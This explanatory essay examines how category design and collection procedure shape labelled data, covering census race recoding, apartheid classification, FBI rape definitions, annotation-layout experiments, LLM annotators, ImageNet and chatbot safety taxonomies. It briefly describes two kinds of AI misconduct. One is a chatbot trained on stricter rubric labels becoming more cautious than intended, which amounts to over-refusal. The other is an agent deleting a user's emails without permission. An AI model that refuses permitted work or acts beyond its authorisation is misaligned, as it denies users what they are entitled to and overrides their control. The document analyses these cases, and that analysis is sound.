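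The best indirect evidence comes from two other government surveys. In the American Community Survey, which questions a sample of households every year, the multiracial share jumped from 3.4% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2020, when the survey adopted the new form and coding. The pandemic disrupted the 2020 survey, but Starr and Pao found a similar break when they compared 2019 with 2021. The number of Hispanic people recorded as white alone fell by about two-thirds, while the number recorded as white and Some Other Race rose about eightfold. The Current Population Survey kept its old procedures, and Ventura and Flores found no sharp change in it. A sudden shift in how Americans see themselves should have appeared in both surveys.

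Starr and Pao also point out that the multiracial count rose by almost 700% among people aged 65 or more and by smaller percentages in younger groups. If more mixed marriages and births were the cause, the count should have grown fastest among the young. These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because so few older people were counted as multiracial in 2010. In percentage points, the rise was larger among children (from 5.6% to 15.1%) than among adults (from 2.1% to 8.8%). But nobody born after 2010 was an adult in 2020, so births during the decade can't explain the adult increase.

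In the published totals, people recorded as white and Some Other Race accounted for 17.6 million of the 24.8 million increase, and people recorded as Black and Some Other Race for another 0.7 million. Without these two groups, the multiracial share rose from about 2.3% to 4.1%. This calculation only roughly separates real growth from the effects of procedure, because some people in the two groups marked both boxes themselves, and the recoding also affected other combinations. For example, the count of non-Hispanic people recorded as white and American Indian grew by 2.3 million.

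Ventura and Flores adjusted the 2020 answers to the 2010 rules more carefully, using survey data on ancestry. They estimate that the new processing doubled the multiracial share of the whole population and multiplied it by seven among Hispanic people. They also followed people born in the same years from one survey to the next and found real growth, particularly among Asian and Black Americans. On this evidence, the multiracial population is growing, but most of the jump in 2020 came from the new processing.

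The recoding affected other figures too. The *Washington Post* reported that the number of people who identified as white alone had fallen for the first time since 1790. By the Bureau's figures, Hispanic people accounted for 14.1 million of the 19.3 million drop, and among everyone else the white-alone count fell by only 2.6%. Starr and Pao add that the recoding could classify a person who marked only "White" as white and Black because of a write-in answer, and the civil rights enforcement rule would then count that person as Black.

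### Why "Some Other Race" grew so large

The 2020 census recorded 49.9 million people as Some Other Race, alone or together with another race. That was more than the 46.9 million recorded as Black, and it made a residual category the second-largest racial group in the country.

Of the 49.9 million, 45.3 million were Hispanic. On the form, people first answer whether they are Hispanic and then choose a race from a list that doesn't include "Hispanic". Many people don't make this distinction, and PRB's *Census questions about race and ethnicity have evolved over time* explains that answers such as "Mexican" or "Salvadoran" mean more to them than "white" or "Black". The share of Hispanic people recorded as Some Other Race alone was 42.7% in 1990, 42.2% in 2000, 36.7% in 2010 and 42.2% in 2020. Unrelated answers would be unlikely to produce such a steady share, so most of these people were probably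 missing the same option.

The recoding then added many people who hadn't chosen the category. Between 2010 and 2020, the number of people recorded as Some Other Race alone rose by 46%, while the number recorded as Some Other Race together with another race rose by 733%, to 22 million.

OMB's 1997 standard had no "other" category, and the Census Bureau once proposed to remove that category from the 2010 form. Congress prevented this by forbidding the Bureau to spend money on census race data that lacked the category. According to Jensen and Jones, the purpose was to give an option to Hispanic people who didn't see themselves in OMB's list.

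The Bureau produces a modified file for users who can't work with the Some Other Race category, such as those who compare census counts with birth and death records, which often lack it. For each person recorded as Some Other Race alone, the Bureau has traditionally looked for someone in the same household or a nearby one who gave a specific race and the same answer about Hispanic origin, and copied that race. Like the redistribution of garbage codes, this assumes that people in the residual category resemble those outside it. If a person has both Some Other Race and a specific race, the Bureau keeps only the specific one, so the 19.3 million people recorded as white and Some Other Race are again counted as white alone, and most of the multiracial boom disappears.

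A combined question offers "Hispanic" alongside the races and lets people mark as many as apply. Peña and Rios-Vargas (2023), who work at the Bureau, report that this format cut the share of people choosing Some Other Race from 7% to under 0.5% in a 2010 experiment. In a larger test in 2015, the share recorded in that category, alone or with another race, fell from 10.2% to 1.5%. The Bureau also tested a Middle Eastern or North African category. Without it, 12% of people with those origins appeared under Some Other Race, compared with 3% with it. These reductions came from naming the groups that had been missing, whereas the leftover diagnoses for eating disorders shrank partly because psychiatrists widened the existing definitions.

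OMB adopted both changes in 2024, but they create new difficulties. About 70% of Hispanic people in the 2015 test marked only "Hispanic", so their answers don't show whether they are also white or Black. The Funders Committee reports that some Afro-Latino advocates oppose the combined question because people might mark "Latino" and leave out "Black". It's also unclear who would count as multiracial. About 30% of Hispanic people in the test would qualify if marking "Hispanic" and "White" is enough, but only 5.5% would if a person needs two of the older race categories.

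### The proposal to stop asking

OMB has postponed the timetable for the 2024 standard twice, most recently to March 2027, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*. On September 10, 2026, the Census Bureau proposed asking nothing about race or ethnicity in the 2030 census, although every census since 1790 has recorded race in some form.

In the proposed rule, the Census Bureau (2026) argues that the Constitution requires a count of persons in each state, that this count should be "colorblind", and that questions about race could distort it. Contreras (2026) reports in *Race questions face new fight ahead of 2030 Census* that the Bureau also thinks more people might return a shorter form, and that existing government records could replace some questions. The American Community Survey and other surveys could still ask about race.

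Opponents reply that the census has other uses. Courts and legislatures rely on its race data to draw voting districts and enforce the Voting Rights Act. This requires figures for individual city blocks, which a sample survey can't reliably provide. In Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026), the census consultant Lowenthal says that the American Community Survey isn't meant to count the population and that the census supplies the benchmark. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organization, says the proposal would make Latinos less visible. Businesses have also objected, and the Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) warns that the change would "hobble" market research.

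The Bureau hasn't explained how it would produce detailed racial counts without the question, or whether government records would replace people's own answers. It already uses records to fill gaps. In 2020 it took race from an earlier census or survey response for 3.2% of the population, and from other records for 1.5%. Jensen and Jones describe several problems with this method. Records match people's own answers much better for some groups than for others. In Medicare data, the match was best for Black people and worst for American Indians and Alaska Natives. People also change how they identify, and old records contain only the categories offered at the time, so records from a form without a "Middle Eastern" option can't show who would have chosen it.

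Heavy use of records would also partly reverse the move to self-description, which is one of civil rights advocates' objections. A census can drop the word "race" without relying heavily on records. Australia's census stopped asking about race after 1976 but still asks people about their ancestry, birthplace, language and Indigenous status.

The Bureau extended the deadline for comments from October 13 to November 2. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the proposal, counts 149,928 submissions. An outside analysis of the first 52,424 published found that 86% opposed the proposal as a whole, which also covers the treatment of noncitizens. Contreras points out that commenters are not a representative sample. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) records that 153 House Democrats filed comments against the rule and 45 House Republicans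 filed in support.

The Bureau was still publishing comments on November 10. It must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by April 1, 2027, and the exact questions a year later. NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) predicts legal challenges and notes that a new president could reverse the plan after taking office in 2029.

### Race classification in South Africa

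The American recoding changed national totals, but the people reclassified probably never knew about it. In apartheid South Africa, the Population Registration Act of 1950 required a register that classified everyone as white, "native" or coloured. This classification determined where people could live, which schools they could attend and whom they could marry.

The act defined a white person by appearance and by general acceptance as white. It defined a coloured person as anyone who was neither white nor native, so more than a million people were legally in a residual category. Appearance and acceptance could conflict, and the law gave no precise test for either. Officials and appeal boards looked at skin and hair and asked about a person's friends and habits. Some pushed a pencil into a person's hair to see whether the pencil would fall out.

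Sandra Laing was born in 1955 to parents whom the state classified as white. Her school expelled her when she was ten because of her appearance, and officials reclassified her as coloured. Her parents fought the decision. In 1967 parliament changed the law so that descent would count for more than appearance, and she was classified as white again. She later lived with a black man and asked to be reclassified as coloured so that she could legally live with her children. Bowker and Star call this kind of case torque.

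South African officials reclassified about a thousand people in 1985, roughly 700 of them from coloured to white. The country had more than four million white people, so these cases hardly affected any national total and would barely have changed a comparability ratio.

### Two definitions of rape

For more than eighty years, the FBI's national crime statistics defined rape as "the carnal knowledge of a female forcibly and against her will". This left out male victims, penetration with an object, and oral or anal penetration. The force requirement also left police unsure how to record attacks on people too drunk or drugged to resist. Police could put many of the excluded attacks under "other sex offenses", but the FBI published only the number of arrests for that category, so attacks that led to no arrest didn't appear in the national figures.

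In 2013 the FBI began collecting figures under a new definition of rape. It covers any penetration of the vagina or anus, or oral penetration by another person's sex organ, without the victim's consent. The victim can be of either sex, and the attacker doesn't have to use force. For several years the FBI published estimates under both the old and new definitions.

| Year | Old definition | New definition |
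|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 85,141 | – |
| 2013 | 82,109 | 113,695 |

The 2013 count of rapes was 38% higher under the new definition than under the old one. Comparing the old figure for 2012 with the new one for 2013 would have suggested that rape had risen by a third in a year, when the count under the old definition had fallen by nearly 4%. The Census Bureau did not publish a similar pair of counts for the multiracial population.

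The FBI's two counts are still estimates, because many police departments reported under only one definition. Departments that already sent in details of each incident, however, recorded rape, sodomy and sexual assault with an object as separate offenses, so the FBI could add the three together for the new definition or calculate the count under the old definition from the same records. The FBI stopped collecting figures under the old definition in 2017 but continued to estimate them for a time to keep its 20-year table comparable.

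Neither definition affects complaints that police don't record as crimes. In 1999 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* revealed that the city's police had spent years filing thousands of sexual assault complaints under "investigation of person", a code that didn't stand for any offense. Those complaints were missing from the city's rape figures, and a broader definition of rape would not have added them until someone recoded them.

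## Experiments that vary how labels are collected

The form, the coding and the population all changed between the 2010 and 2020 censuses. Researchers who study annotation can change only the form, train a model on the answers to each version, and check whether the models differ.

### Marking features or judging violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether annotators who check for listed features produce the same labels as annotators who judge directly whether a rule is broken. They invented four rules, each banning three features.

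| Rule | Any of these breaks it |
|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text or pictures on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Apartment dogs | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive |
| Forum comments | Negative about race, religion or similar traits; threatening; obscene |

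The researchers chose 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule and recruited 3,373 people in all through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group marked which features each item had, without knowing that there was a rule. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, counting a violation whenever someone had marked at least one feature. Another group read the rule, judged whether the item broke it and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group labeled every item.

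The people who marked features produced more violation labels under all four rules, even though the two groups' labels should have matched, since an item breaks the rule only by having one of the features. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The share of individual items on which the groups differed significantly ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. The figure for comments is weak evidence by itself because a test with a 5% threshold can flag that many items by chance, but the average over all the comments did differ reliably. The effect was largest for contested items. Among meals that split the feature group 80 to 20 or more evenly, 63% showed a significant difference.

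Errors in marking features could explain some of the gap. A person who wrongly marks each of three features 5% of the time will produce a violation on 14% of harmless items, because one wrong mark is enough. But the people judging violations also marked features less often when they gave their reasons, for 11 of the 12 features. They seem to have perceived the features themselves differently, for example by seeing the dog in the same photograph as smaller.

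Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations. The people judging violations knew what the features were for, so a third group marked features after learning the context, for example that the clothes should suit an office or school. Their labels still differed from the violation judgments. For comments, the context widened the difference, from about 4% of items to about 10%. On smaller samples, the researchers also tried asking whether an item complied with the rule rather than whether it broke it, and asking for the judgment after the features rather than before. Neither change made a significant difference.

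They favor the explanation that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Calling a dog large when it isn't is a harmless mistake, but wrongly saying that it breaks the building's rules could hurt its owner.

The researchers did not strictly randomize participants across conditions. They released each condition's tasks in successive batches and barred anyone who had worked on one condition from the others. They also paid slightly more for judging violations, because it took longer. The difference remained after they adjusted for age and gender, which they knew for only some participants, and it's hard to see why people in a later batch would judge fried food more leniently.

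They then trained models on each kind of label, using ResNet-50 for images and ALBERT, a small language model, for comments. They tested the models on new items against the judgments of people who knew the rule. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and found too many violations. Their accuracy dropped about as much as it would from adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching to the right kind of label improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with only 2.1% for switching to a larger model.

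Models trained on different groups' labels can give opposite verdicts. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other find a violation in a photograph, log loss pushes the first group's model toward 0.6 and the second's toward 0.4, on either side of a 0.5 cut-off.

However, this is a loss of accuracy only if the people who judged violations were right. Balagopalan and colleagues assume they were because the goal is to automate human judgment, but they accept that the correct way to apply a rule is an open question. A landlord who wants the pet rule enforced exactly as written might prefer the stricter model.

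Developers face the same choice when they use a rubric to break down a judgment about a chatbot's reply. They could ask annotators whether the ibuprofen reply "leaves out a relevant drug interaction" and have software mark it "harmful" if they say yes. If the result carries over, this will label more replies harmful than asking the same people directly whether a reply is harmful, and the chatbot will learn to be more cautious than any of them intended.

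### Five layouts for two labels

A form's layout can also change the labels, even when its questions and definitions stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 Americans to one of five layouts for labeling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. Three annotators labeled each of the 3,000 tweets in each layout.

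| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Layout A produced the fewest labels of each kind. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators could tick both boxes, but some may have stopped after one. Seeing the labels side by side may also have led them to treat hate speech and offensive language as alternatives. In either case, the categories would have worked partly as if they were exclusive, even though the form let them overlap. The experiment can't separate these explanations,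 and the researchers regret not adding a version of layout A with the boxes in reverse order.

They trained ten copies of BERT, a language model from 2018 with about 110 million parameters, on the labels from each layout. They compared the models' predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For offensive language, the models from layouts B to E agreed closely with one another, at 0.86 to 0.90, but the models from layout A agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. For hate speech, agreement ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, and no layout's models clearly differed from the rest.

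These figures are hard to judge because no layout had a second group of annotators to provide a baseline. Some of the disagreement between models may come from the particular people who did the labeling. Differences between annotators could explain much of the spread for hate speech, but they can't easily explain why layout A stands apart for offensive language. The models agreed across layouts more than the labels did, which suggests that training averaged out a good deal of individual disagreement. For hate speech, agreement between the majority labels from different layouts was only 0.48 to 0.60.

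Kern and colleagues found that models did no better on test labels collected with the same screen layout as their training labels, which suggests that the layouts did not teach different versions of "offensive". No layout clearly produced the best models either. In the study of invented rules, however, matching the training question to the test question helped under all four rules. Changing what annotators have to decide therefore seems to affect a model more than rearranging the screen, although three labels per tweet may have been too few to reveal a small advantage from matching layouts.

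Both studies also used unusually difficult material. Balagopalan and colleagues picked items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present. Kern and colleagues sampled tweets from an older dataset and deliberately included some that its annotators had disagreed about. Those annotators had been unanimous on only 36% of the sample. Ordinary data has more clear cases, so the way labels are collected would probably change the overall percentages less.

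### When one label depends on another

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers came closer to changing the categories themselves. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) studied how the structure of a hate speech task affects its labels. The slides *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) describe the design, in which 1,007 people labeled 20 tweets. One group chose whichever of "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" fit best. A second group answered a question about hate speech first, then one about offensive language only if they said no. The third group answered the question about offensive language first, then the one about hate speech only if they said yes, so in this version hate speech was a kind of offensive language.

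| Form | Hate speech | Offensive but not hate speech | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

The last form left far more tweets without a label. Annotators could not use it to mark a tweet as hateful but not offensive, such as a politely worded argument for deporting an ethnic group, so an annotator who saw a tweet that way had to either call it offensive or leave it unlabeled. The experiment used only 20 tweets, so the exact percentages would not carry over to another dataset.

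The tweets annotators had just seen also affected their labels. They called the same middling tweets hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder ones and 33% after seeing worse ones. A written definition doesn't prevent annotators from judging each item against the last few they saw.

Half of the forms also offered "don't know", which would have suited the third annotator of the ibuprofen reply. Beck (2025) concludes in a later review, *Improving Annotation Quality*, that the option's value is still unclear. It spares people from choosing a label they think is wrong, but it also lets them skip any item that takes some thought. The researchers didn't train models on these labels, so the experiment can't show how a "don't know" option would affect a learned objective.

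### Annotators' own views or a written standard

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks annotators for their own views, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one view spelled out in the guidelines. They want dataset builders to choose one and say which, because a dataset that follows neither approach represents neither annotators' opinions nor any policy well.

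To show the difference, they randomly split 60 annotators into three groups and had everyone label the same 200 tweets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, another scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
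| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People given a short definition agreed with each other no more than people asked how they felt. The two groups also disagreed about much the same posts, so the people with the definition were probably still relying on their own opinions. When a developer's guideline defines "harmful" in a sentence, labels that appear to follow the company's policy may instead reflect the opinions of a few dozen annotators.

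Annotators can agree closely even when the detailed guidelines they follow are wrong, but outsiders can read written guidelines and object to them. Röttger and colleagues also recognize that guidelines never cover everything and that annotators fill the gaps with their own judgment.

Descriptive labels suit other purposes, and they are expensive because capturing a population's range of views on a single post takes dozens or even hundreds of people. It makes little sense to collect those views and then keep only the majority's. A developer can instead train on soft labels, which record how annotators' judgments were distributed. Coyne's three models address the separate question of whether annotators should have the authority to set the standard.

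Balagopalan and colleagues argue that both approaches have annotators judge facts, since neither has them judge whether a post breaks a rule. This distinction is less clear for detailed guidelines, because deciding whether a post meets written criteria for hate speech is close to deciding whether it violates a policy. Still, two forms with the same criteria could produce different labels if only one includes a notice that the post will be removed.

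### Separating the sources of disagreement

Low agreement alone doesn't reveal whether the posts were hard, the annotators careless or their opinions different. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from psychological testing to separate these. An annotator i has some tendency to label an item j correctly on occasion t:

Y*_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

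Here μ_j stands for the true label, β_j for the item's difficulty, ρ_i for the annotator's steady habits and σ_ijt for passing influences such as tiredness. When a question may have no single right answer, they replace μ_j with μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is the annotator's own consistent reading of that item.

In the ibuprofen example, the vagueness of the user's question is part of β. An annotator who is strict about everything has a high ρ, and one who clicks the wrong button contributes to σ. An annotator who thinks a chatbot must ask about other drugs contributes to δ, and would give the same answer next month. To separate δ from σ, researchers need the same annotators to label the same items more than once, which the physicians in the HealthBench study never did.

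Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, for 500 pairs of sentences, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. When the researchers defined an error as a departure from the group's favored label, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74) than between annotators (0.30). When they defined it as an answer that the annotator who gave it later rejected, errors varied far more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). Whether errors seemed to come from hard items or inconsistent annotators therefore depended on the definition of error.

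From this and a further test, Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators mostly had stable interpretations of their own. The further test, which measured how often each person accepted each other person's answers, supports this conclusion less than they suggest. They say that if people had stable interpretations of their own, acceptance should vary far more between the writers of the answers and between particular pairs of people than between items. But the variances were 0.02 for writers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was for reviewers, which could simply mean that some were harder to satisfy. Four people are also too few for firm conclusions about how annotators differ.

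The model has no term for the form, and Chew and colleagues leave the effects of task design to later work. If everyone uses the same form, its effect, including that of its categories, is the same for everyone and becomes part of the estimated truth, μ_j. If four annotators all put the ibuprofen reply under "safe" because there was no better category, they would all appear accurate.

### Language models as annotators

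Developers increasingly use language models to label data, and models don't get bored or hurry to finish. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested whether this makes their labels more consistent. They gave the 3,000 tweets from the layout experiment to seven models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. They kept the definitions fixed and varied whether a model labeled hate speech and offensive language together or separately, whether it saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it also had to state its confidence. They ran each of the 12 resulting designs three times.

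Repeating a design with the same model produced labels that agreed well, with a median kappa of 0.91. Changing the design lowered agreement to 0.76. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labeled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. The choice of model mattered most. Given the same tweets and definition, GPT-5.4 labeled an average of 18.6% as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%.

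Small changes in design also had hard-to-predict effects. Showing tweets in batches lowered the share labeled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. It raised the share labeled hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so a correction that works for one model could make another worse. Asking models for their confidence changed the labels too, and the stated confidence poorly predicted which labels would stay the same under a different design. It was more closely related to how reliably a model would give the same label again than to how well the model agreed with people.

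Reiter and colleagues calculate that someone estimating the share of offensive tweets from this sample would normally report a margin of error of 1.5 points either way. The margin rises to 11.1 points after allowing for the choice of design, and to 12.8 after also allowing for the choice of model. A developer who ran one prompt three times and got nearly the same answer each time would not see this added uncertainty.

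The language models appeared more sensitive to design than the human annotators did. The standard deviation between designs was 5.6 to 5.7 points for the models and 2.7 to 3.3 for the annotators. But the annotators had five layouts and never worked in batches or stated their confidence, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The safer conclusion is that replacing annotators with models doesn't remove the effect of design.

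This study measured labels and didn't train new models on them, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot trained on GPT-5.4's labels would behave differently from one trained on GPT-4o-mini's. It would be surprising, though, if a 21-point gap in what counts as hate speech had no effect.

### Preference data and the missing experiment

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and fewer experiments have tested how to collect them. Lambert describes designing the collection interface as more art than science, because few researchers have studied how small changes to it affect the answers.

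The closest experiment is in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). Participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a simple game, where each move loses a point, each coin gains one and reaching the goal gains 50. A person could prefer the clip that collects more points, or the one that shows better decisions given where the vehicle is heading. A clip in which the vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from the goal can collect more points than another clip but show worse decisions.

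The researchers tried to steer people toward one standard by displaying the relevant quantity, by training them, or by changing only the wording of the question. Displaying the quantity and training people both worked well. However, training people in one game and testing them in another may have tired them, and it had no effect for one standard. Changing the question helped for some standards in some settings. The researchers also found that reward functions learned from the answers can match the game's true rewards better when people follow the standard the learning algorithm assumes.

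The standard is hidden context, in the sense used for the ibuprofen replies. Participants had the same choices throughout, but the instructions changed what "better" meant. The result may not carry over directly to chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the standards they compared largely coincide when a model gives a single answer, as chatbots usually do in training.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on training reward models for chatbots, includes a small comparison of labeling methods using real preference data. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. Giving annotators guidelines and notes on what a good answer to each request would need increased the gain to 1.1 points, and access to search engines and other chatbots increased it further. However, each method used a different subset of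 the data, and the choice of subset alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points, nearly the whole gap between 0.4 and 1.1. Annotators chose between two responses under every method, so the comparison varied what they knew but kept the categories the same.

No published study appears to have randomly assigned annotators to different sets of categories and then trained a reward model on each group's labels. Work such as OpenAI's safe-completion training changes the categories a chatbot learns from but does not randomly assign annotators to them. The classifiers in the two main experiments are far smaller than a modern reward model and start with far less knowledge, so they may depend more on their labels.

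The missing experiment would be simple. Researchers could have two groups of annotators label the same medical replies, one using "safe", "harmful" and "other", and the other using those categories plus "right for most people, dangerous for some". They would then train a reward model on each set of labels and see which scores a careful answer above a brisk one. They would also need a third group to label the replies using the original list. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the first two models differ because of the categories or because different people did the labeling.

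## Audits of datasets and of systems in use

Auditors usually can't run an experiment like that, because they have no say in how a company labels its data. Instead, they read the list of categories, look through labeled examples, or try out a finished system and record what it does.

### ImageNet's dictionary categories

ImageNet, first released in 2009, is a collection of millions of photographs that has been used to train many image-recognition models. The computer scientists who built it took its categories from the nouns in WordNet, a database of English word meanings begun in the 1980s. They searched the web for pictures of each noun and paid workers on Mechanical Turk to check the results.

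WordNet's compilers wanted to record how English words relate to one another, so they included insults along with job titles. ImageNet used the same entries to label photographs of strangers. *Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2019) describes a photograph of a woman smiling in a bikini, with a label that included "slattern", and one of a young man drinking beer, with a label that included "alcoholic". ImageNet also inherited WordNet's hierarchy, which placed "bisexual" under "sensualist" (Jin, 2022, *Seeing the Unseen*).

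Crawford and Paglen put a model trained on these categories online and called it ImageNet Roulette. Visitors uploaded photos, and the program gave each face the closest WordNet label. According to Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019), some people got "woman" or "person", while others got "microeconomist" or a racist term.

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) describes the ImageNet team's review of all 2,832 of the dataset's categories for people. The team judged 1,593 of them offensive or sensitive and announced that it would remove the roughly 600,000 images they contained. Raters then scored the other 1,239 for how easily each word brings a picture to mind, and only 158 scored high enough to keep. Many of the words rejected at this stage named something a photograph can't show. Nobody can recognize a microeconomist by sight, for example, so a model trained on that label can only learn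 what the people in those pictures happened to look like.

In The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removal but doubted how far "technical de-biasing" could resolve the deeper issues. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (2024) examined past and present versions of the dataset and reported dehumanizing content, duplicates and a lack of consent from the people pictured.

The "person" labels probably had little direct effect on working products. Most researchers used a smaller version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories, and Wired (2019) reports that only three of those were for people: scuba diver, groom and baseball player. ImageNet Roulette showed what a model learns from the full list of "person" labels, but it didn't show that other systems had learned the same thing.

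The smaller version had a different fault, which did affect the models trained on it. Only one label per photograph counted as correct, although many photographs showed several things. Workers had only confirmed that a photograph showed the object named in the search that found it, and hadn't chosen the best category from the whole list. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found that about a fifth of the images contained objects from more than one category. If a photograph shows a desk, a screen and a mug, training rewards a model for guessing which of the three the original search was for.

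Some categories also overlapped. ImageNet has both "sunglasses" and "sunglass". WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but the pictures in both categories mostly show eyewear. When Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) checked the best models' remaining errors for *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, they found that nearly half were not errors, because the model had named something that was in the picture.

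### How clients' categories reach annotators

ImageNet's makers borrowed their categories, but companies that pay for labeled data often write their own. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied how these categories reach annotators. They spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients and interviewed 24 people, including annotators, managers and computer-vision practitioners.

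Labeling began when a client turned its needs into instructions. Annotators then interpreted each image using categories they had not chosen, and people at the companies largely took these categories for granted. Earlier research had mostly blamed biased labels on annotators' personal views. Miceli and colleagues argue that this explanation overlooks the interests of the people above the annotators, and they recommend that dataset documentation record those power relations.

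Fieldwork of this kind can trace where a category came from, but it can't measure how much the category changed the labels, because nobody labeled the same images under other instructions. Confidentiality agreements also kept the researchers from disclosing details about the clients. Top-down instructions aren't necessarily a fault, since under Coyne's extension model annotators are supposed to apply the designers' judgment. The arrangement fails when annotators can see that a category doesn't fit but can't get it changed.

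### Twelve hazards, merged and split

Safety taxonomies for chatbots have the same kind of influence over annotators, and many of them are public. *AILuminate*, the MLCommons benchmark, is a common reference point and covers 12 hazards. Four are kinds of crime: violent, nonviolent, sex-related, and the sexual exploitation of children. The others are weapons that kill indiscriminately, self-harm, hate, defamation, breaches of privacy, violations of intellectual property, sexual content, and "specialized advice" on medicine, law, money or elections. For an earlier version, the working group spent ten weeks drafting categories, interviewed 12 civil society experts and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) compares the result with 17 other taxonomies and finds similar categories in them.

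Other developers have since rearranged the list. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reduces the hazards to seven for a filter small enough to run without a graphics processor. Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) divides harmful content much more finely. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines nine existing datasets into one collection, GuardZoo, with its own list.

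| Scheme | Categories | Main differences from the MLCommons list |
|---|---|---|
| da Cruz Filho and colleagues | 7 | Merges violence with weapons, hate with defamation, privacy with intellectual property, and all three sexual hazards |
| *YuFeng-XGuard* | 28 | Splits crime and hacking into several kinds each; has no category for copyright |
| Mo and colleagues | 15 | Adds politics, misinformation and the actions of AI agents; has no category for professional advice |

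da Cruz Filho and colleagues merged hazards when public data had too few examples of one to train on, or when two seemed to share the features a filter would look for. These are reasonable engineering grounds, but they have nothing to do with how serious each harm is. Ordinary pornography and the sexual abuse of children now share a category, and the designers need a separate rule that always gives the second the highest severity. They acknowledge that converting the seven categories back into the original hazards loses information, as the mathematics of merged labels predicts.

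Mo and colleagues added "agent safety" because the older lists had no category that fit some of the things AI agents do well. For example, an agent that deletes a user's emails without permission hasn't produced hateful or violent text or broken into anything. Their list also includes sensitive information about organizations and governments, but not about private individuals.

More categories also mean more overlap. In GuardZoo, 35% of the unsafe samples belong to two or more categories. *AgentDoG* (2026), a safety filter for AI agents, attributes such overlap to flat lists that mix different criteria. It instead labels each case separately by where the risk came from, how the agent went wrong, and what harm resulted.

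A safety filter trained on one list of harm categories doesn't necessarily work with another. Mo and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety filter, on GuardZoo. The 8-billion-parameter version correctly classified samples as safe or unsafe 70% of the time, but when it had to name the right categories, it scored 3.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. After further training on GuardZoo's labels, its accuracy rose to 88% and its category score to 69. The first category score was so low largely because Llama Guard had learned a different list, so it doesn't show that the model couldn't recognize the harms.

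### One medical reply under different schemes

The brisk ibuprofen reply, a general reassurance with no warning and no question about other drugs, shows how much can depend on the scheme. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, collected the published definitions of 17 schemes, including Llama Guard's and those of Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. Going by the definitions alone, the reply would probably get these labels:

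| Scheme | Nearest category | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
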